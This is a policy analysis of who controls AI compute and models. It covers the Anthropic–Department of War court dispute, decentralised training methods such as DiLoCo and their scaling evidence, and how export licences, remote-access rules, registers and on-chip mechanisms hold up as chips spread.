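Anthropic's contract, by contrast, prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Since 2024 the Department of Defense (now also known as the Department of War) had used Claude for work related to military operations. This account comes from an April 2026 court order that The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

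In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the appeals court's opinion.

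Anthropic and the department disagreed about who should decide which uses of Claude were safe. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic considered Claude unready for safe use in those two roles, while the department held that it must make that judgment, not a private company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the department, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a vendor of critical software creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses".

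Some of the facts are also disputed. A department memorandum said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

The department made its two designations under different laws, and the courts have reached opposite results. In August the California court set aside the designation made under a military procurement statute. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. It said it did not disagree with the California court's reading of the first statute, which defines risk more narrowly.

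The appeals court's reasoning depends on how a developer influences its model. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic replied that it had no back door into the department's systems and no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department can't go on using AI systems "trapped in amber". It accepted that Anthropic's motives were noble but held that they made no difference.

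This is a persuasive description of a developer's power. If Anthropic has no way into the department's systems, it cannot change a copy already running there. But when better models appear every few months, an old copy soon loses its value, and whoever trains the next model chooses how it behaves. A developer's power over its customers therefore grows with the pace of progress. Nvidia's power over a customer also depends on supplying the next product. However, a new chip will compute whatever its owner runs on it, whereas a new model may decline a task that the old one performed.

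The ruling is more doubtful as a reading of the statute. Every developer of a closed model retrains it, so by the court's reasoning each of them could be a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson noted in her dissent that the neighbouring words in the law include "sabotage", which suggested to her that Congress meant deceptive and hostile acts. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), criticises the court for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words pointed to a different meaning.

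On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The panel's decision stands until the court agrees to rehear the case.

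Anthropic could refuse to supply the model the department wanted, and the department could stop buying from Anthropic, but neither could make the other give way. The dispute also did little for oversight in the ordinary sense, because the designation protects the government as a customer and does not require Anthropic to test its models or report what it finds.

### Remedies for each layer

Powerful owners of hardware are usually accused of excluding others by charging too much, favouring their own projects or refusing rivals. Open access and competition law are suited to this problem. A regulator can require a provider to rent on equal terms, block a merger or separate a cloud business from a model business. Governments can also buy compute for those who lack it, such as the academics, start-ups and poorer countries that Heim and colleagues mention. If the worry is instead that the wrong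 people have too much access, export rules can restrict who may receive chips. A government that wants broad access at home and tight limits abroad will use both kinds of rule, and both are relevant to a company like Megaspeed.

These remedies deal with who has the hardware. They fit models less well because much of the worry about models is about how developers behave. Suppose one developer trains a model that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus and doesn't test for that ability. Splitting the developer in two would produce two companies with the same model and possibly the same carelessness. It would be more useful to require tests before release and reports to a regulator when something goes wrong, and to make developers legally liable for the harm. Competition law would still be useful if, for example, a developer with the only good model overcharged everyone who depends on it.

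The choice of remedy also affects who gains power over the industry. Heim and colleagues warn that companies may capture the regulators of compute, and the House inquiry produced an example. Teter told the committee that a senior Commerce official sent him draft national-security conditions for selling H200 chips to China. He passed them to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and presented their position on a call between government agencies. This account comes from the Republican majority, which adds that Teter was assisting the official and joined the call at the official's request. The seller, which stood to gain from the sales, was thus the channel between the regulator and the buyers, though a regulator may have good reason to ask buyers whether its conditions are workable. Heim and colleagues recommend safeguards such as public consultation, whistleblower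 protection and court review. The Anthropic litigation suggests that duties on developers need the same safeguards, since a broad power to punish a company for its conduct can also be used to punish it for a disagreement.

### Does wide access to compute disperse power?

Heim and colleagues describe large concentrations of compute as an economic and political resource, and warn that companies, regulators and governments could all abuse central control of it. This risk is an argument for dispersal. If thousands of owners held the chips instead of a few companies, nobody could shut out a critic, a competitor or a whole country, and new developers could start up without asking permission. Researchers with their own machines could also examine models that anyone can download, without depending on a large company for access.

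The reply is that distributing compute widely removes the power that comes from controlling chips but not the power that comes from controlling models. A hospital that could rent all the compute it wanted at a tenth of today's price still couldn't build a frontier model. To use the best one available, it would have to accept the terms of one of five or six developers, which choose what the model will do and may keep a better one for themselves. The developers could buy the same cheap compute and would no longer depend on any single provider, so dispersing the hardware could leave them freer than before.

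Which side is right depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. If the lag is short, the hospital can download nearly everything it needs, and cheap compute gives it real independence. The reply is stronger if the lag is longer, as the private tests suggest, or if developers stop publishing open models. On present evidence, wide access to compute would help people who need a good model a lot, but would do much less for anyone who has to keep up with the owners of the best one.

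Publishing the models themselves would disperse power more thoroughly, but it would leave developers with little control over how their models are used. If Claude had been an open-weight model, the Pentagon could have downloaded it, trained it not to refuse tasks and run it on its own machines without Anthropic's technical help. Anyone else with enough chips could have done the same, and Anthropic would have had no practical way to stop them.

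## Can frontier models be trained on computers in many places?

Large developers already combine compute from multiple data centres to train a frontier model. Kryś and colleagues could point to several such models by mid-2025. It is less clear whether many separate owners with ordinary internet connections could do the same. That depends on how much data the sites must exchange, how much worse the model gets if they exchange less, and how many good chips they have between them.

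### Why training normally needs fast links

The simplest way to spread a run is to give every site a full copy of the model and different text to learn from, which engineers call data parallelism. One step of training then goes like this:

1. Each site runs its share of the text through its copy and calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how to change that parameter to improve the predictions.
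2. The sites send each other their gradients and average them.
3. Every site changes its copy by the same average, so all the copies are identical again.

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one site had processed all the text. But the sites have to exchange as many numbers as the model has parameters at every step.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 bytes for each number. One exchange is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, which takes 160 seconds over a link of 10 gigabits per second. If a step takes 10 seconds of computing, the share of time left for training is:

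combining after every step: 10 ÷ (10 + 160) ≈ 6%

combining after every 500 steps: 5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 160) ≈ 97%

This estimate counts one transfer in one direction, although averaging usually involves about twice as much traffic, and it assumes that the link never slows down and no machine fails. It also ignores that sites can reduce delays by compressing what they send and computing while the data travels. Most importantly, it doesn't account for the quality of the model, which may be worse because combining after every 500 steps is a different way of training.

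Over home internet connections, training would be far too slow if the computers combined their results after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes an upload speed of 60 megabits per second and a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Each exchange of results would take about eight days, so the 235,000 exchanges in the run would take about 5,000 years.

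### Combining less often

The best-known remedy is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts from the same shared copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own data, for H steps (500, for example).
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from those it started with, and the sites average these differences.
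4. A second optimiser treats the average difference as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared copy, which goes back to every site for the next round.

With k sites, the average difference is:

Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

where θ is the shared set of parameters at the start of the round and θᵢ is what site i has after its H steps. The update in step 4 uses momentum, meaning that some of the movement from earlier rounds carries over. This works much better than simply averaging the copies.

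The risk to quality comes from the second step. While the sites train separately, each copy of the model adapts to its own data, and averaging several good sets of parameters may not produce a good one.

In the main 2023 experiment, training with infrequent exchanges did little apparent harm to the model. The researchers trained a model of 150 million parameters in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then used DiLoCo on eight workers for 64,000 more, combining the workers' results every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means better text prediction), against 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same compute and data. Ordinary training with eight times as many updates did better than both, at 14.72, but took eight times as long. However, perplexity was 2.9% higher with an exchange every 1,000 steps than with one every 50.

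These were tiny models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters, combining the copies after every 30 steps. With eight copies, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than data parallelism's for the smallest model but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion parameters. With two copies, DiLoCo did slightly better than data parallelism at 4 and 10 billion. This is encouraging for large models, though with four copies the penalty rose from 0.18% at 4 billion parameters to 0.29% at 10 billion.

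Loss falls so slowly as compute rises that making up a one percent penalty takes a lot more compute. Epoch AI calculates from these results that a developer training with eight copies instead of one would need 1.5 times as much compute to get an equally good model. If every further eightfold increase in copies multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as much as a run with a single copy. That is a long extrapolation, since the 2023 experiments stopped at 64 copies.

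### Streaming and decoupling

Later versions reduce the remaining waiting time. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes. The sites exchange a few layers of the network at a time, which lowers the peak load on the link, keep training while the data travels, and send each difference in 4 bits instead of 32. For a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens, total traffic fell from 4,418 terabytes to 11, and the final loss was the same as with data parallelism. In the example above, the 4-bit differences would total 50 gigabytes and take 40 seconds to send over the same link. The sites could spread that transfer over the 500 steps without stopping.

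The paper's simulations suggest that its method would need a link of 1 to 5 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time when training a model of 100 billion parameters, while data parallelism would need about 300 gigabits per second. The largest model trained in the paper had 4 billion parameters.

Every site still had to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, removes this requirement. Each group of chips trains at its own speed and sends pieces of its model to a central program. The program waits for a minimum number of groups (which can be one), allows a short grace period for others, and then combines what has arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that breaks down catches up when it returns.

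The Google team tested this on a model with 5 billion parameters. They simulated the failures of a far larger system with 1.2 million chips, each breaking down about once a year, so that one failed about every 26 seconds. Eight decoupled groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for data parallelism that can drop and readmit broken machines. Average scores on text tests were nearly identical, at 69.8 and 69.7. The method also worked with a mixture of older and newer chips, and with extra chips available for only part of the run.

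Those last abilities would suit a coalition of owners using whatever hardware they have. But *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a system for one company, in which a central program controls the model and Google's own software allocates the machines. The largest model in these four Google papers has 10 billion parameters, so how well the methods work for a frontier model can only be extrapolated from the published evidence.

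### One developer with many sites

A rich developer needs DiLoCo less, because it can buy faster links. It usually spreads a training run across sites to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (which calls distributed training "decentralized") reports that in the United States, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities are also wary of building lines and power stations for one very large customer that might go bankrupt.

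The study describes a training run that would draw 10 gigawatts, more than the largest American power plant can supply. The data centres would sit beside 23 gas-fired plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre would connect them in a ring. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips and could carry out a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. That is a hundred times the size of the run that trained Grok 4, the largest at the time.

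The 23 sites combine their gradients after every step, so the model is as good as one trained in a single building. The only difficulty is the network between the sites. Epoch considers a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained in steps of about five seconds, and allows a quarter of a second for each exchange of gradients. Light takes only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre, but moving the gradients requires a connection of 6 million gigabits per second between neighbouring sites, 600,000 times as fast as the link in the example above.

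This is affordable. Epoch estimates that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for building the data centres and $150 billion for the servers. Even if all computing stopped during the exchanges, the training run would take at most five days longer.

This is a feasibility study, and nobody has built the network. Epoch doubts that these particular power plants would have the capacity ready, and notes that a developer would need permits in many states and have more connections that could fail. It expects companies to prefer one big campus for as long as they can get the power, and to link several only at scales above about 10 gigawatts. But on a smaller scale, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

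The argument is convincing because it depends on a standard training method and on money that the largest companies have. One developer would still control all 23 sites.

### Volunteers and small companies

People who can't lay their own fibre have to rely on DiLoCo and related methods. INTELLECT-1, the 2024 run with 30 providers, was the first large demonstration. Jaghouar and colleagues ran it for 42 days, starting with four machines of eight H100s each and increasing to 14 machines. Each machine trained alone for 100 steps, about 38 minutes, and then the machines exchanged their weight differences in 8-bit form.

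Training slowed when the machines were farther apart. The median exchange took 103 seconds when all the machines were in the United States, 382 seconds with Europe added and 469 seconds with Asia as well, so the share of time spent computing fell from 96% to 86% and then 83%. The run continued when machines joined or left one at a time, but when four out of twelve disappeared at once, the team had to restart from a saved copy.

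Covenant-72B, completed by early 2026, was about seven times as large and left its chips idle less of the time. Lidin and colleagues reduced traffic more than 146-fold by having each participant send only the 64 largest values out of every 4,096, in 2 bits apiece, and keep the remainder to add to later rounds. Each round had 20 minutes of training and a 70-second exchange over connections with an upload speed of 110 megabits per second, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, but on average only 17 had their contributions counted in each round. With eight B200 chips each, those 17 had about 136 chips, a small cluster by commercial standards.

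The finished model scored 67.1% on the MMLU test, just above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that was trained on almost twice as much text. It scored lower than Llama 2 on some other tests, including one of everyday reasoning. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, says the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looks old-fashioned in 2026.

Compared with frontier runs of about the same date, even the largest decentralised runs are small:

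| Decentralised run | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Frontier comparison (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 6 × 10²² | GPT-4 generation, about 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 to 300 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ | Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 to 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 2.6 × 10²² | Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 to 19,000 |

The last of these is the closest to a volunteer effort. Avraham and colleagues ran it for 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards, and it used less than half as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Each card held only some of the model's layers and passed intermediate results to the next card. Frontier training runs had grown again by the end of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had used an estimated 2,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

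Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a newer project with more parameters than any of these. An early training run for the 100-billion-parameter model used single chips scattered around the world and ran at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. That is a notable speed for such hardware, but a model's size and training speed don't show how much training it received. Even the amount of compute used to train a model can be a poor guide to its ability. Lidin and colleagues tested Consilience, a decentralised model with 40 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options gives 25%. INTELLECT-1, trained with about a fifth of the compute, scored 32.7% on the same version of the test.

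### Could the volunteers catch up?

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up after about five and a half years. However, they started from almost nothing, and their growth appears to have slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which came out 15 months earlier, but according to the figures in the table, the gap with the frontier widened over those 15 months.

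Epoch thinks bandwidth will not stop these projects, because they have yet to combine all the known methods of reducing traffic. Finding enough chips is harder. If we generously assume that its machines suited the work, Folding@home at its peak could have supported a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which would have matched GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin is a more hopeful precedent, since it pays people to contribute. Its network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum spent on AI hardware would buy roughly a gigawatt of capacity, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A project would have to attract investment on that scale while frontier developers continued to raise theirs. Epoch concludes that decentralised projects are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, which seems right.

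Reinforcement learning could make it somewhat easier to train models across many places. Much of the work is having a model attempt problems and scoring the attempts, which machines can do separately with a slightly outdated copy of the model. INTELLECT-2, from the same company as INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 nodes in this way, and the machines that generated attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the model. But the project started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model whose initial training somebody else had already paid for. The company went back to a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger run of the same kind.

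Decentralised training matters even at a thousandth of the scale of frontier training, because the cost of training a model with any given ability keeps falling and some decentralised projects may have no responsible company for a regulator to approach. However, it does not give volunteers a way to build the most capable models.

### States that pool their compute

Governments have more money than volunteers and can build proper data centres, but few outside the United States and China have enough chips in one place. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) examined whether distributed training could solve this problem for Europe. They reviewed the technical literature, consulted experts and estimated how much compute and power would be available.

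They expect that spreading training across many sites would make power much easier to secure. European countries could apply to connect many smaller sites at the same time, through different national queues, instead of waiting for one grid to supply several gigawatts. The politics would be easier too, because more countries would get a data centre and the jobs and investment that come with it. A joint project could build on the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a European Union body that already buys and runs shared supercomputers.

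But pooling computers doesn't increase the total number of chips. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele count about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation in Europe at the start of 2026, compared with 1.4 million in the United States. Including planned capacity, they expect Europe to have 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million. The United States would then have about six times as many as Europe, down from about eleven times.

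If all 123,000 chips in Europe's present stock trained a single model for 100 days at 30% of the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the run would use roughly 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Lower-precision arithmetic might double that. So Europe could, in theory, train a model not far below the frontier, but it would have to stop using the chips for everything else, including the many smaller experiments that developers run before a large training run.

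The chip counts are uncertain. Epoch puts the world's stock at about 16 million H100-equivalents, most of it in the United States. RAND's American total is far below that, so RAND evidently counted a narrower set of machines. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the European Union's share of world compute at about 5%. Applied to Epoch's total, that would be 800,000 H100-equivalents, more than six times RAND's count and plenty for a frontier-sized run. But American cloud companies own some of the machines in Europe, and a European government can't simply assign those to a joint project.

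The Forum argues that mid-sized states can develop competitive frontier models if they pool compute, talent and data. The RAND study supports the more limited claim that distributed training could combine European chips that are otherwise stuck in clusters too small for frontier work. However, RAND names a lack of capital as the main cause of Europe's lag, and no training method would fix that. The participating states would also have to agree on who designs the model, who may use it and whose data rules apply.

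Of the three arrangements, only a single developer with many sites is realistic at the frontier now. States could plausibly pool their computing power to train frontier models within a few years if they buy far more chips and put one organisation in charge. Volunteers still fall short by a factor of about a thousand. Cheap and plentiful chips would help states most, because hardware is a large part of what they lack and they can afford fast links between their sites.

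## Which hardware controls still work when chips are widespread?

The spread of chips weakens some hardware controls far more than others, because the controls depend on different kinds of concentration. Export licences work because few factories make advanced chips. Identity checks are easiest when few companies rent chips out. A register of large clusters reveals training runs only if those runs need large clusters.

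The controls also differ in how close they are to working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. Mechanisms rated "currently deployable" already exist as production systems or working prototypes, while "near-term" ones need engineering time but no new science. Those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Most of the mechanisms that are ready gather information or work through administrative orders. Those that would enforce a limit inside the chip are years away.

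### Export licences

A company that wants to send advanced AI chips to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these controls as currently deployable and cites an assessment that they have been "mostly successful", although some chips have reached China through third countries. The controls are strong because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation, and limits on the sale of ASML's lithography machines make it hard to build more.

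Export licences can still work when hundreds of firms buy chips, because the same few plants make every chip and a government can attach conditions to the sale. Control is harder after the sale, because each additional buyer could resell the chips.

BIS has widened its rules as chips have spread. In May 2026 it confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips depends on where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia counts as Chinese (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Since 19 November 2026 sellers have also needed a licence to export them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion.

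A government could instead license sales everywhere. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, would have done this by sorting countries into tiers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and allied governments, and has now formally removed most of it. Such a system would become more useful as more countries acquired chips, but more governments would then have a reason to object to it.

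Even direct sales to China now depend partly on conditions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for some chips with case-by-case review. Under the rule, a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The recipient must also check its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users connected with any of eight places, including Russia and Iran. The buyer thus has to police access for the American government, and its compliance is harder to verify than a shipment.

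Distributed training does little to weaken export licences. Kryś and colleagues point out that training methods that need less communication change how a developer can use its compute but don't reduce the amount it needs. GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 220,000 H100s running at half their peak speed for 100 days, whether in one building or several. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect large holdings of chips, and controls on their sale, to remain important for the foreseeable future.

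Export licences can influence who trains a frontier model as long as it is hard to get enough chips to do so. If several hundred firms each owned enough, licences would have little influence on who could train one, though they could still delay the arrival of faster chips.

### Control over use instead of possession

BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer that couldn't buy a chip could therefore rent one in a third country without breaking American export law. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports suspicions that Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the Nvidia investigation, sold this kind of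 access.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is in one of those countries. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment.

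The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The threshold is low by frontier standards. At half their peak speed, 760 H100s would need about ten months for the main training phase of DeepSeek's V4-Pro and about 80 years for GPT-6 Astra.

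Spreading chips across several sites doesn't automatically avoid the limit. Morrison Foerster explains that it also applies to "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources and balance their work as a single system. A data centre that first serves other customers can also come under the rule if it later switches to Chinese ones. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence rules.

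The rule concerns use, but the government enforces it largely through the supply of hardware. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that needs Nvidia's next chips, but it would matter much less to one that was content with its existing machines or could buy comparable chips from a manufacturer beyond American control.

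The government also depends on suppliers and operators to identify users. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's requirement for "robust due diligence" on customers, including indirect ownership. A few large cloud companies can employ lawyers to trace each customer's parent company, but hundreds of small operators in dozens of countries would do it less consistently. In the five newly added countries, buyers with American headquarters don't need a licence if the exporter files reports. This may encourage concentration, since American cloud companies can expand there more easily than local ones. The rule is too new for there to be any evidence of its effect.

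### Registers and inspections

A chip register gives each advanced chip an identity and records its movements from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as near-term. The register can start out complete however many buyers there are, because it begins at the factory. But more owners mean more sales and disposals to record, and each entry depends on honest reporting. In a case like Megaspeed's, investigators would at least know which chips to look for.

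A cluster register lists large computing installations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on clusters with fast links between machines and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A size threshold like this assumes that a training run of concern needs one large cluster, but distributed training makes that assumption less reliable. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers could arrange their hardware to evade registration and monitoring, and recommends countermeasures including chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

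Spreading a run over more sites can even help inspectors. Suppose they visit a random tenth of all registered data centres each year, and would recognise a forbidden run at any site that takes part in it. The chance of discovery is 10% if the run uses one site. If it uses ten, the chance is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

This assumes that every site is on the register and that inspectors arrive without warning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, but visits are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspecting a tenth of several thousand sites would take far more staff than inspecting a tenth of sixty.

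### Are scattered sites too big to hide?

Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider fears about training models across scattered sites overstated, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Each site would still be too big to keep secret, and connecting the sites would require large, visible construction projects to lay optical fibre. Only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, wherever the buildings are, so a government could track their chip purchases.

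The argument about size is strong for today's frontier runs. The 220,000 H100s in the example above would draw about 275 megawatts, and someone has to buy the chips and obtain the electricity even if the machines are far apart. The argument about ownership is less helpful here because it relies on concentrated ownership, which would disappear if chips were widespread. If hundreds of firms owned large data centres, a government could still find the buildings but would struggle to tell which ones the same developer was using.

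Utilities already meter power, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. But electricity records can't show whether a data centre is training AI, because climate simulations and financial modelling also draw steady power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no published figures on how often power monitoring would misclassify such work as AI training.

Transformer also warns that reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread over many places, might not require large sites or new cables. Developers have relied more on reinforcement learning since they introduced reasoning models, so the warning matters more now, though it applies less to a frontier model's initial training.

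### Identity checks and workload monitoring

Identity checks, or know-your-customer rules, require a compute provider to find out who its customers are, who owns them and what they want the machines for. Banks have similar duties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold. They wouldn't have to look at the customer's data or code. The paper rates identity checks as near-term and identifies coordination between providers as the main difficulty.

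These checks are necessary because compute can be rented widely, but having many providers makes them less effective. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for splitting a training run among providers to avoid oversight. They think training methods that need less communication make this more feasible, and they expect it to be hard to detect unless providers share information, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. Three providers could agree among themselves to share information, but several hundred would probably need a public body to collect their reports, and the law would have to require those reports.

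Identity checks also don't cover developers that own their chips. SpaceXAI mostly uses its own data centres, so for most of its work there is no outside provider to carry out the checks.

Workload monitoring relies on classifiers that infer what a customer is doing from signs such as power use. These classifiers were 95% accurate in tests, but their errors become a bigger problem as chips spread. If the world had only 20 large clusters, inspectors could visit them all. If it had 1,000, with ten training frontier models and the rest doing unrelated work, a classifier that was right 95% of the time about each kind would correctly flag nine or ten clusters and wrongly flag about 50.

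Monitoring would be harder in practice because many of the 1,000 clusters would be training smaller AI models, which look similar. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that accuracy also falls when a run is spread across several providers. It rates monitoring as deployable now where customers cooperate, and in the near term where they don't.

### Mechanisms inside the chip

A mechanism inside the chip goes wherever the chip goes, so in principle it works just as well with many sites and many owners. The version closest to use checks location. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

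distance ≤ (speed of light × response time) ÷ 2

Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 17 milliseconds, it can't be in Guangzhou. A slow connection only makes a chip appear farther away than it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the software version of this check as near-term and cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, costing under $1 million over several years.

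Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, possibly as part of its annual defence bill. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the text that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The department could choose location signals or "periodic" audits, among other options. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can hide things before they arrive. The objection is sound, because "periodic" audits need not be unannounced.

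The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

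Location checks help against smuggling but not against remote use, since a rented chip in Malaysia would correctly report that it is in Malaysia. Limiting training itself would require chips that record their own work or can't run without permission. The H100 already has counters that record operations, but its designers meant them for debugging, and they have little protection against tampering. The chip can also run code in a sealed environment and certify what ran there. This might one day let a developer prove that a training run stayed below a legal limit without revealing the model, but the current version doesn't support work spread over many chips.

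One proposed off-switch would place 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Each block would use up to 40,000 transistors, for a total of up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Each would periodically need a new cryptographic licence and would disable part of the chip if none arrived. Another design puts a separate guard processor in a tamper-proof case, where it would check everything that goes in or out of the AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says both need further research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four years for wide deployment.

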